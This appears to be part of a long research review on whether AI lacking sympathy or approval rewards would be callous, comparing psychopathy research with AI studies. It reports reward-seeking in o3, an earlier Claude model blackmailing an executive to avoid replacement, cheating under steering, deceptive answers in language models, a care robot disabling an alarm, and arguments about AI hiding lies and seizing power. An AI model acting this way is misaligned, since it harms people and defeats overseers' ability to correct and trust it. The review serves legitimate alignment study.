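In the toy example, a boy who fears only a scolding leaves toys alone while an adult is watching and grabs them when the adult has gone. A model might similarly learn to do what is rewarded by the grader, which is whatever scores its answers, instead of what its developers intended. Researchers call this reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking. The simulated boat famous for spinning in circles to collect points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward, so it was not reward-seeking. A model that could cheat on a test but refrains because it expects the grader to catch it is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

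A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told them apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other swapped those preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

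The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run for capability, without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version nearly always kept its promise when honesty was rewarded and hardly ever did when it wasn't. It also matched the grader's preferences more than the early version did on coding evaluations about style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

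These results cast doubt on the tests in the previous studies, because a reward-seeking model would do well on an honesty evaluation if it predicted that honesty would score well. But the o3 versions had no safety training, so the figures do not apply directly to the models people use. The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

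One theory is that varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind is rewarded only there, while working out what the grader rewards can help on all 100. *Physics of RL* finds that, in a mathematical toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, describes a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. This could eventually explain why o3 and Olmo gave different results, but measuring the pressure towards a trait is not enough to show how to remove it.

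### Fear and desperation inside a model

The training signals contain no feelings, but a model may still represent feelings because it has learned from so much text about them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" or "desperate", and recorded the pattern of internal activity for each one. They could then measure these patterns in other situations, or "steer" the model by artificially strengthening a pattern.

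Some of these patterns respond to danger to other people. When a user mentioned taking a dose of Tylenol, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose rose to life-threatening levels. The patterns also affect what the model says it prefers. When asked to choose between pairs of activities, it strongly preferred being trusted with something important over helping defraud elderly people. Strengthening the "hostile" pattern while the model read about an activity made that activity less attractive to it, and strengthening the "blissful" pattern made the activity more attractive.

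Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a test in which the model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that an executive who is about to replace it is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time; the released version rarely does. Strengthening the model's representation of "desperate" made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it less common. Weakening "nervous" also made blackmail more common, as if the model had lost some hesitation.

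That last result is the closest parallel to Lykken's hypothesis in this work, since reducing something like anxiety removed a restraint. But desperation does not fit the picture of the cold psychopath. It also increased cheating on impossible programming tasks, sometimes while the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A composed tone therefore does not prove that such a pattern is inactive.

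The emotion patterns in the model's activity mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment, including the emotions of other characters. The researchers found no lasting mood, and Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything. The patterns come from pretraining, though later training changes when they become active. A model can therefore have something that works a little like fear even if no stage of its training punished it in a way that it could feel.

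The blackmail experiments altered patterns representing the blackmailer's own emotional state, while Blair's theory is about the victim's. A closer test would be to weaken only the model's representation of the executive's fear and measure whether blackmail became more common. If it did, the model would have been using another person's distress as a reason to stop.

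## Artificial agents built to respond to others' distress

A victim's distress affects AI training only if someone scores it. Several researchers have tried to make its effect automatic by building agents whose own rewards or choices depend on how another agent is doing. Most of these agents run in small simulated worlds that clearly show what the added signal does, but it is hard to tell whether it would work elsewhere.

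### Trading places with a cat

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, started from the golden rule. In ordinary deep Q-learning, a neural network learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. Their agent also imagines swapping places with another agent and uses the same network to estimate how well it would do there. It then chooses actions by a second estimate, which it trains towards

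β[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − β)γ max Q(s″, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, s″ is the new situation with the two agents swapped, and γ discounts later rewards. The selfishness weight, β, is unrelated to the β in the softmax formula. The agent is an ordinary selfish learner at β = 1 and considers only the other's position at β = 0.

In the first test, a robot shared a small grid with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned a point for every step it kept operating, up to 500. In a collision, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. The game ended if the robot was harmed, but if the cat was harmed, it disappeared, which removed the only danger to the robot.

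Suppose the robot expects 10 more points if it hits the cat and 8 if it doesn't, and that the cat's position is worth 0 after a collision and 8 otherwise. Hitting the cat is worth 10β and sparing it is worth 8, so the robot spares the cat if β is below 0.8. In the experiment, less selfish robots harmed the cat less. They took longer to learn and survived less well, but eventually found ways to keep operating without hurting it.

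In the second test, a robot collected batteries that a simulated human could also use, and each extra battery was worth less than the one before. Equal weights produced the most even split. At β = 0.25 the robot ended up with fewer batteries than the human.

A fixed penalty of 100 points for harming the cat also worked, but a programmer has to think of the cat in advance to write such a penalty. For the empathic robot, the programmers had to supply the cat's location, even when the cat was out of sight, and build the swapped view by hand. The method also treated the cat's goals as the same as the robot's. Bussmann and colleagues point out that this can be wrong, since a robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall but a cat does not.

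Senadeera, George and colleagues (2023), in *EMOTE*, addressed this last problem. If the learner collects green pellets and the other agent heads for red ones, an "imagination network" redraws the scene with the colours swapped, so that the learner can interpret the other's behaviour in terms of its own preferences. In four grid games, the learner could take a small penalty to open a door for the other agent, or earn points by harming it. Learners with this network often opened the door, and they harmed the other agent less than selfish learners did. But they inferred the other agent's goals from its movements, which would be little use with a victim who can't move.

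### Agents coupled to a partner's hunger

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) separates knowing about another's need from being affected by it. Each agent has an internal energy level that is healthy at a certain value. The agent's "drive", D, measures how far the level is from that value, and its reward is proportional to the fall in D.

The first environment imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner, which has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a one in ten chance of dropping to low at each step. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps, the episode ends.

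In two of the four versions, the Partner's drive counts towards the Possessor's own:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

| Version | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's energy affects its reward | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Hardly ever to pass food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Hardly ever to pass food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | To pass food often, needed or not |
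| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | To pass food mainly when the Partner was low |

In the paper, an agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. A Possessor with high energy that passes food instead of eating it takes a 10% risk of its energy becoming low, which raises its drive by about 0.29 on average. Feeding a hungry Partner lowers the Partner's drive by 2.94. This adds 1.47 to the reward of a coupled Possessor but nothing to that of an uncoupled Possessor, even one that can see the Partner is hungry. The result in this environment therefore follows from the reward function, and the simulation mostly confirms that the agents can find the best policy.

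Yoshida and Man repeated the test in two slightly more complex worlds. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food along a row of five squares. In the other, both agents moved around a flat field, and hunger or an occasional accident could leave either one too weak to move until the other brought food. The field is the more informative test because each agent might need rescuing later, so selfish agents could in principle have learned to trade favours. Again, only coupled agents helped.

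This looks very much like the usual account of psychopathy, in which a person knows that someone is suffering and is not moved by it. The resemblance follows partly from Yoshida and Man's definition of cognitive empathy as information with no effect on reward. Their affective agents also differ from people, because the Partner's hunger changes the agents' reward without their perceiving it, whereas a child has to see or hear someone crying before being affected.

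In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, agents learned to infer a partner's internal state from outward emotional signs, which is closer to the human case. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found that helping also depended on coupling in a differently built agent. Helping stopped when Sanyal switched the coupling off or shuffled the partner's signals. In a one-step version of the food problem, the agent began to share only when the coupling strength reached about 0.91, much as the boy in the toy example stops grabbing only when w exceeds 0.5. Under a heavier metabolic load, coupling no longer guaranteed a rescue.

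### Whether the agent must be vulnerable

In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore, Kingson Man and colleagues proposed in *Science Robotics* that robots need to be vulnerable to have real empathy, rather than just recognise or imitate feelings. A robot that can be damaged would have something at stake, and could learn from its own experience what damage means to others. Findings in rats fit this idea to some extent, since rats that had been shocked themselves were more likely to avoid shocking a neighbour.

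The later experiments suggest that vulnerability isn't enough, because Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents could themselves starve but still let their partners starve. Vulnerability may not be necessary either, at least for helpful behaviour, because agents without bodies can cooperate if their choices take a partner's results into account.

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built agents of this kind. In active inference, an agent chooses actions that minimise a quantity called expected free energy, G. In their model this is essentially the expected payoff with the sign reversed, plus a term that favours learning about the partner. The agent combines its own G with its partner's:

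G = (1 − λ)G_self + λG_other

This λ is the weight on the partner's payoff. The agents played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got nothing.

Selfish agents never cooperated with each other, even when they had a model that learned to predict their partner. Two empathic agents with the same prediction model and λ = 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds. When one of these empathic agents met a selfish one, it kept cooperating while its partner defected. It scored 4.99 fewer points per round than its partner, and the largest possible gap was 5.

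The empathic agent doesn't defend itself against a defector because cooperating is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3 to it, while defecting is worth only 1. The partner's gain counts as a good result, however the partner came by it. Smaller weights can be worse, so making an agent care a little about others doesn't necessarily make it a little nicer. At λ = 0.3, the agent gives in to a defector (1.5 against 1) and cheats a cooperator (3.5 against 3).

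### Self-other overlap in language models

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to change how language models represent other people. They used pairs of sentences about someone who planned to steal something and needed a room suggested. The sentences in each pair differed only in whether that person was "you" or "Bob". Training made each model's internal activity at one chosen layer more similar for the two sentences.

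The models were then tested on a story in which the model and a burglar named Bob want the same valuable object. Bob asks which room it is in, and naming the wrong room counts as deception. Before training, all three models deceived Bob almost every time in a "treasure hunt" story that was not used in the training.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | When told to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after training |
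|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

The effect was large and generalized well in the two bigger models. Those two models lost a little general ability, with scores on a standard test falling from 8.8 to 8.4 and from 9.0 to 8.5. The models could still say where Bob believed an object was, so they had not simply confused Bob with themselves, although CalmeRys's score on this task fell from 100% to 95%.

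It is less clear that greater overlap caused the honesty. In Gemma, the first measure of overlap across the whole network did not change, and Carauleanu and colleagues found an increase only when they looked at a different set of layers. The test also does not involve anyone in distress. A model that has learned to advise Bob as it would advise itself will tell him where the valuables are, which is honest but bad for their owner. For the work to bear on Blair's theory, the researchers would have to test whether the same training makes a model less willing to hurt someone for a reward.

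### How a brain could recognise suffering

Blair assumes that children are predisposed to find others' distress unpleasant, but he doesn't explain how genes could attach an unpleasant reaction to a thought such as "Zoe is upset", when the child has to learn the concept of Zoe. None of the designs above addresses this hard question, because they either give the agent direct access to its partner's state or payoff or rely on a language model that already knows about people, and a newborn has neither.

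Steven Byrnes offers a possible mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). It has four parts.

1. The brainstem and hypothalamus contain crude innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of a person. When one fires, it raises a flag that means, roughly, "I am thinking of someone".
2. Other circuits learn to predict innate reactions from whatever the person is thinking. Someone who has been startled by spiders becomes tense on hearing that there is one behind them. In the same way, the flag can come up when Zoe is only on the phone or in a memory.
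3. Attention controls what these circuits learn. One of them learns only while a person attends to their own body, so it comes to link the idea of feeling bad with actually feeling bad.
4. When the flag comes up, attention briefly leaves the person's own body. If the idea of feeling bad is active at that moment, it probably concerns Zoe. The circuit from the third step responds to it anyway, and the innate system can treat that response as a sign that Zoe feels bad.

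The innate system then produces displeasure if Zoe is a friend and pleasure if she is an enemy. The reaction is stronger when dealing with her feels important.

Byrnes is confident about the first two parts, fairly confident about the others, and regards the circuit that produces compassion or spite as speculative. Nobody has found the neurons for the flag. Byrnes guesses that the amygdala learns which situations are stressful for oneself, while the circuit that reads other people's feelings is in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. This guess fits the evidence on people, because it would allow someone like S.M. to lose her amygdala and most of her fear and still care about others.

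### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the output of this circuit according to what the other person is thinking about. Sympathy Reward is the pleasure people feel when a friend or someone they admire seems happy, and the displeasure they feel when that person seems to be suffering. Approval Reward arises when the other person is thinking about the person feeling it, so it makes people want to be liked and to avoid blame. Sympathy Reward resembles the signal in Blair's theory, while Approval Reward is closer to the approval that Kochanska's fearless children may work for.

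Byrnes expects a future AI that learns as the brain does to be ruthless without Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and he asks whether programmers could write both into its reward function. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests letting the AI watch many videos of people, finding and labelling its internal concepts for human emotions, and using ordinary face and speech detectors to signal the presence of a person. For Approval Reward, the AI would also need to talk to real people. Programmers could choose whose approval it values, a choice parents don't have with their teenagers. Byrnes would leave out the human drive to enjoy enemies' suffering. Nobody has built such a system, and he says the ideas greatly need scrutiny.

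### Cheaper ways to stop the crying

An agent penalized for detecting signs of distress has a reason to get rid of them, and helping is only one way to do that. Suppose a care robot looks after a woman with a painful injury, and its reward is −(effort) − w × (detected distress), with w = 1.

| What the robot does | Effort | Distress it detects | Distress she feels | Outcome for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
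| Nothing | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Treats the injury | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sedates her against her wishes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Leaves the room | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | −0.2 |
| Switches off her alarm | 0.1 | 0 | 4 | −0.1 |

The robot does best by switching off the alarm. Raising w makes inaction worse but doesn't change the other four rows, so a more sensitive robot would still do best by switching off the alarm. Yoshida and Man's first agents could not fail in this way, because the coupling used the partner's true energy level. An agent faces this risk once it has to judge need from outward signs, as any agent dealing with people must.

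Byrnes's design partly deals with this, because Sympathy Reward responds to the belief that someone is suffering as well as to the sight of it. If the robot still believes the woman is in pain, leaving scores −4.2 and switching off the alarm scores −4.1. But beliefs and attention can also change in self-serving ways. Byrnes argues that Sympathy Reward gives people a motive to look away from a sufferer and think about something else, or to decide that the person is an enemy, doesn't matter or is really fine. He finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend, and attributes this to the wish to be seen as compassionate, anxiety that holds their attention, love, and a general interest in people. He suggests making it rewarding for an AI to pay attention to people.

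The same motive might explain why some children avoid looking at frightened eyes. They may find other people's fear unbearable, rather than reacting to it too weakly.

Even a robot that never looks away would still prefer sedation (−0.5) to treatment (−1). Sympathy Reward favours making people feel good whether or not they agree to it, and Byrnes gives the examples of lobotomies and antidepressants slipped into drinks. He adds that a very powerful AI with only this motive might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. He relies on Approval Reward to prevent that. If the thought of the woman's disapproval lowers the robot's reward for sedation by more than 0.5, treatment becomes its best option. The thought alone must be enough, because she won't complain once she is sedated.

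An AI can win approval by flattering people or hiding what they would object to, and a powerful enough one might alter people so that they admire it. Byrnes worries that honesty in people depends partly on a small chance of being caught, which would mean little to an AI far more capable than anyone checking on it. But he argues that people also take pride in being honest when nobody will know, and he concludes that such pride can survive a great imbalance of power, though only in some kinds of design. He thinks the most promising design would start from something the AI likes for its own sake. An AI that innately dislikes confusion and delights in understanding might come to take pride in being honest, whereas one that starts from wanting a particular person's approval would more easily learn to seem honest. He is still unsure how this pride in being honest develops, even in people. His best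 argument for combining the two rewards is that some intermediate strength of sympathy should have an effect without overwhelming everything else. That is plausible, but it gives programmers no way to find the right strength.

The last problem is deciding whose distress the AI should respond to. People have been indifferent to the suffering of slaves and upset about teddy bears, and an AI could make either mistake. Byrnes would tune its detectors to people and rely on people's concern for animals to protect them, which may do little for animals whose suffering people tolerate. Detectors for faces and voices might also miss someone who appears only as a name in a file, like the tenant whose landlord wants a dishonest letter. Responding too broadly wastes help on things that feel nothing and lets anyone who can display distress convincingly direct what the AI does, though the selfish partners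 in the Prisoner's Dilemma took advantage without pretending.

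## Whether AI without social reward signals would be callous

Byrnes wants programmers to write Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward into future AI because he expects it to be callous without them. With psychopathy as evidence, the argument runs like this:

1. People become kind partly because innate social rewards make other people's feelings and opinions matter to them.
2. Psychopathy shows that intelligence and an ordinary upbringing are not enough when these rewards are weak.
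3. An AI trained by reinforcement learning does not have these rewards.
4. Nothing else in its training does the same job.
5. So it will be callous unless its programmers add them.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the fourth premise, which is easy to leave out. An article from USC Dornsife suggests that AI agents are sociopathic by nature, because sociopathy is impaired empathy. That standard is too broad, since it would also apply to objects that can't feel empathy, such as a fridge. *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) goes straight to a remedy, which is to give AI a built-in motive to maximise the reward of others.

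### Byrnes's version

Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a dialogue with a fictional optimist, is the fullest statement of the view that AI without social reward signals would be callous. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Byrnes uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean an AI that lies, cheats and steals whenever doing so benefits it, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies.

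He is describing a future "brain-like" AI, not today's language models. This AI would learn a model of the world, use that model to plan, and get its goals from a reward function.

Byrnes notes that a clod of earth cares about nobody but isn't ruthless, because it can't do anything. An AI that founds a company and runs it for years must have some way of finding actions that work, and Byrnes knows of only two. It can search for actions that bring about an outcome it wants, which he calls consequentialism, or it can imitate skilled people. Reinforcement learning and planning rely on the first method, and they select whatever actions raise the score, even if those actions hurt people. He argues that people mostly avoid acting this way because evolution gave them social instincts.

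His evidence includes a list of programs that exploited loopholes in their scoring, such as one that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. The list shows that such programs optimize exactly what the score measures, but it is weaker evidence about callousness because a program that plays Tetris has no representation of people.

Byrnes uses the word "sociopath" mainly to describe how the AI would behave, and his reasoning about algorithms would be unaffected if psychopathy had nothing to do with weak social rewards.

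He is also less certain about some kinds of AI than the title suggests. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he says that agents trained by reinforcement learning will lack Approval Reward unless programmers put it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. But he says he doesn't know whether language models will stay considerate as they grow more powerful.

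### Models that learned manners from people

Language models are the obvious objection to the fourth premise. Their developers did not build in anything like Sympathy Reward, yet the models are mostly considerate because they learned from text written by mostly considerate people. Byrnes accepts this and thinks imitation also explains nearly everything the models can do.

*Foom & Doom 2* uses invented figures to show that how much a training stage seems to contribute depends on how it is measured. A model's chance of writing a difficult proof might be 1 in 10⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after preference training and 30% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Measured in powers of ten, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the increase. But someone who needs the proof would care much more about the rise from 1% to 30%. Neither measure shows which stage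 determines how the model treats people.

Byrnes also doubts that preference training can remove hidden callousness. Suppose that, of 100 tendencies a model picks up in pretraining, 60 are kind and stay kind, 3 are kind only until betrayal is advantageous, and 37 are rude or incoherent. Judges who reward nice answers get rid of the 37 but can't tell the 3 from the 60, so the 3 remain and make up about 5% of what is left. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever succeeds, and he expects that 5% to grow. He doesn't know whether better training tasks could prevent this.

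The evidence so far is mixed. Reward-seeking grew during o3's training, which fits his worry, but researchers did not find it in Olmo 3. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on a model that behaved very badly, but its developers made it that way on purpose, so it can't show what happens by default.

Byrnes's main reply to the objection is that if language models always depend on imitation, they will never get far beyond what people have written, and someone will build superintelligence another way. Engineers might instead get the models far beyond human writing by having them learn from results, but he argues that this would bring the ruthlessness back. The more original work language models do, the more his case depends on this second possibility.

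To defend this claim, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of models in a box for thousands of years and opening it to find whole new sciences, like the ones humans have built since the Stone Age. The models would need to keep changing their parameters to absorb their discoveries, and something would have to separate the good ideas from the bad. He thinks only some measure of success could keep separating them for that long, and that the influence of human text would fade.

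A commenter on the essay replied that developers could keep up the character training. If every later round of training is as large as pretraining, pretraining makes up 10% of the total after nine rounds and 1% after 99. If 5% of each later round is character training, character training makes up 4.5% of the total after nine rounds and 4.95% after 99. Its share therefore need not shrink, but whether 5% is enough depends on how strongly the other 95% rewards callousness. The commenter put the chance of getting "nice AIs" above 50%, but was less confident about superintelligence.

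Another objection is that imitation never gives a model a character at all. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue, one speaker says that predicting the conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk. The other asks why the same reasoning wouldn't show that a model can predict the answers to arithmetic problems without doing arithmetic. Kindness could resemble either case. Convincing imitation kindness is as good as real kindness to the person who receives it, while it lasts, so what matters is whether it would stop once cruelty became advantageous.

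*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* grants that developers can fairly easily select a helpful, harmless character from pretraining, but says it is risky to rely on this for superintelligence.

### Empathy as a side effect of learning

Beren Millidge challenges the first premise in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), arguing that basic empathy doesn't need a special social reward. No brain can experience the reward in every possible situation, so it has to learn to predict reward from its internal description of what is happening. If "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" have similar descriptions, the predictor will treat both as bad. A brain could avoid this by keeping separate concepts for itself and others, but it would need at least twice as much storage and data.

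If this is right, even an AI with entirely selfish rewards might come to care about people, particularly if it represents them as similar to itself. Millidge suggests showing the AI test scenes during training to measure how far its empathy extends.

Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that further learning would soon correct the mistake. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta because it looks similar, but tasting the feta corrects that expectation.

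The update rule can show what they disagree about. In its full form, each feature of a situation has a value, the values add up to one expectation, and the features present share the correction. Suppose a boy's own falls have two features, "pain" and "me", and an outcome of −1. After many falls, each feature is worth −0.5. When he sees a girl fall, "pain" is still present, but "me" is replaced by a new feature, "her", which is worth 0. He therefore expects −0.5 and winces, but he isn't hurt. If each fall he watches removes half of the error, his expectation goes from −0.5 to −0.25, then −0.125, then −0.06. His own later falls revive this expectation a little, but it disappears with enough experience of both kinds.

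The boy's negative expectation about her falls could last in two ways. If he couldn't tell her falls from his own, he would learn an average value for both. With three of her falls for each of his, that average would be −0.25, so he would care about her pain as much as his own but be careless about hurting himself. Alternatively, his brain might block the correction when the pain is someone else's, and the expectation would stay at −0.5. Byrnes favours an explanation of this second kind, which requires a mechanism that evolved for the purpose.

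Millidge conceded much of this in the comments on the original essay. People do become hardened to suffering after seeing a lot of it, and where they don't, Millidge suspects that the brain processes the signal further, for instance by checking whether the sufferer is a friend or an enemy. Millidge presents the spillover as an incomplete solution for designers to strengthen. That is more plausible than empathy that persists without intervention, but it also means that someone has to strengthen it, which is close to what Byrnes says.

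If empathy arises by default, psychopathy needs a separate explanation. Millidge suggests that psychopathic people are bad at learning to predict rewards and punishments in general, and that their weak empathy is a side effect. Hare's experiment with pairs of prisoners fits this explanation, because the psychopathic men's responses were most reduced when they were about to be shocked themselves. But in Blair's 1997 study, psychopathic prisoners reacted normally to threats and weakly only to other people's distress, which a general problem with prediction wouldn't explain. It also wouldn't explain why psychopathic people's excitement about rewards seems intact. Millidge also cites an abnormal amygdala, but brain scans provide poor support for this.

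### What else goes into psychopathy

Indifference alone doesn't lead people to commit robbery. Psychopathy also involves self-interest and impulsivity, and many researchers would add low bodily arousal, which might make ordinary life dull and danger attractive. The second premise omits these traits and attributes the result to one missing factor.

Kozhuharova's pooled correlation of −0.22 between Factor 1 traits and responses to threat gives a rough idea of how much one weak signal explains about callousness. If both measures are normally distributed, about 18% of offenders whose responses to threat are in the lowest tenth would be in the highest tenth for Factor 1 traits, compared with 10% if there were no link. Laboratory measures are noisy, so the true figure may be higher, and the response to distress could matter more than the response to threats, but a man with an unusually weak response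 is still probably not unusually callous.

Byrnes attributes the laziness and impulsivity of sociopaths to chronically low arousal. He regards this as a peculiarity of how the condition arises in human brains, from which we can learn little about AI. The claim about arousal is doubtful. *Psychopathy and arousal* (1977), a review of the evidence, found that psychopaths' arousal was more variable than other people's, with faster and larger changes, rather than generally low. The review predates the PCL-R, so it doesn't settle the matter.

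But his reply doesn't really depend on low arousal. Impulsivity gets people arrested, and an indifferent AI that planned patiently would be more dangerous than the average psychopath.

The argument depends more on self-interest, because an indifferent agent harms people only when it gains something by it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that whatever an AI is trying to do, it could probably do it better if it secretly copied itself across the internet and gathered resources and power. This is a good reason to worry about an AI with large, open-ended goals, but an AI that only wants to finish translating a contract by noon has much less to gain from more resources and power.

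### Punishing what no parent could catch

Parents can't punish a lie they never discover, but developers can ask a model thousands of questions to which they already know the answers and penalise every lie. They can also penalise harms that a child has no opportunity to commit, such as deleting a hospital's records. If this works, a designed penalty replaces the innate social reward, and the fourth premise is false. *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* states the advice as "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions."

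Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying teaches an AI that getting caught lying is bad. In *6 reasons*, he imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following a rule. He expects the robot to learn to want him to notice, without taking pride in following the rule.

Suppose a lie gains an AI 1 point and costs it 10 if someone discovers it. Honesty is worth 0.

| Chance of discovery | Penalty | Cost of hiding the lie | Value of lying |
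|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 | −4 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If the AI hides the lie, lying becomes worthwhile. Doubling the penalty makes honesty the better choice again, but lying becomes worthwhile once more if the AI hides the lie more skilfully. Penalties therefore work as long as checkers keep up with the AI's skill at hiding lies, and Byrnes's reply is strongest for an AI much cleverer than the people checking it.

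Developers can partly read a model's internal activity, which gives them an advantage over parents. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is powerful in people because the brain's reward system responds to their thoughts as well as their actions, so a shabby plan can feel bad before anyone else could know about it. Penalizing an AI for planning to deceive would imitate this more closely than penalizing it for lies that are discovered. The AI might still learn to plan in ways that developers fail to detect.

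In the discussion under *Against empathy-by-default*, Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, argues that because society penalizes hurting people, doing so rarely benefits even a psychopath in a prosperous country at peace, and that most people come to treat such useful rules as moral principles. Byrnes objects that people also learn useful habits like wearing comfortable shoes and using bookmarks, yet nobody feels guilty about losing their place in a book. He thinks rules become moral because people have an innate wish to impress those they admire. An agent without that wish might follow the rules in the 95% of cases where doing so benefits it and break them in the other 5%.

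The objection is fair if the 5% includes chances to seize power. If an AI has only ordinary powers, good behaviour in 95% of cases may be tolerable, as it is with people, provided a reliable police force deals with the rest.

### What psychopathy can prove

At best, evidence from psychopathy shows that people need certain social signals to become kind. It can't show that those signals would be enough to make an AI kind, or that an AI couldn't become kind without them. Similarly, a bird can't fly without its flight feathers, but feathers wouldn't enable a dog to fly, and planes fly without them.

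Even in people, it is uncertain whether missing these signals causes callousness. S.M. lost most of her fear without becoming callous, and many of Kochanska's fearless toddlers developed a conscience through a warm relationship with their mothers, so no single signal seems indispensable. People may need at least one of several, in which case an AI with none of them would still be a worry. But psychopathic people differ from others in many ways besides their response to distress, so researchers can't be sure that the missing signal caused the callousness.

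Social reward signals aren't enough to prevent callous behaviour in people either. People with normal empathy have fought wars and kept slaves. Rats that had avoided shocking a neighbour no longer avoided it when the shock brought two extra pellets.

Psychopathy provides almost no evidence about whether other kinds of training could substitute for social reward signals, because psychopathic people all have human brains and human childhoods, without pretraining on billions of pages or a penalty for each detected lie. At most, the treatment studies in callous children are weak evidence that rewards can improve behaviour without improving empathy.

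Psychopathy strongly supports a more modest claim, that a mind can be intelligent and understand other people without caring about them. This counts against the idea that kindness comes automatically with intelligence, but it doesn't show how likely a callous AI is.

Better evidence would have to come from AI systems themselves, or from people followed since infancy.

| Objection | Premise it attacks | What would count against the objection | What would count against Byrnes |
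|---|---|---|---|
| Models learn kindness by imitation | 4 | Models grow steadily more callous with reinforcement learning, despite continued character training | Models that learn from their own results for a long time stay considerate when they believe nobody is watching |
| Empathy spills over from self to others | 1 | Selfish agents lose all concern for others once they can tell themselves apart from them | Selfish agents with long experience still give up rewards to spare others |
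| Psychopathy has several ingredients | 2 | Patient, self-controlled children who respond weakly to others usually become callous | Most such children become considerate adults even without unusually warm parents |
| Designers can penalise harm | 4 | Penalties make agents hide harm without reducing it | Penalised agents avoid new kinds of harm that nobody could detect |

Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents let a hungry partner starve, but this is at most weak evidence against Millidge. The agents learned in very simple environments and had few of the rich concepts that would make another's hunger resemble their own.

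The tests are also easier to run on language models than on the brain-like AI that mainly worries Byrnes, which nobody has built. Byrnes (2026), in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, contrasts pessimists who reason about superintelligence with the many researchers who study language models. These researchers tend to expect any disaster to come from careless programmers, bad actors or a race between developers. Consistently good behaviour from language models should reassure people about those models, but it would count against Byrnes's wider prediction only if the models also learned to make discoveries far beyond their training text and stayed kind while doing so.
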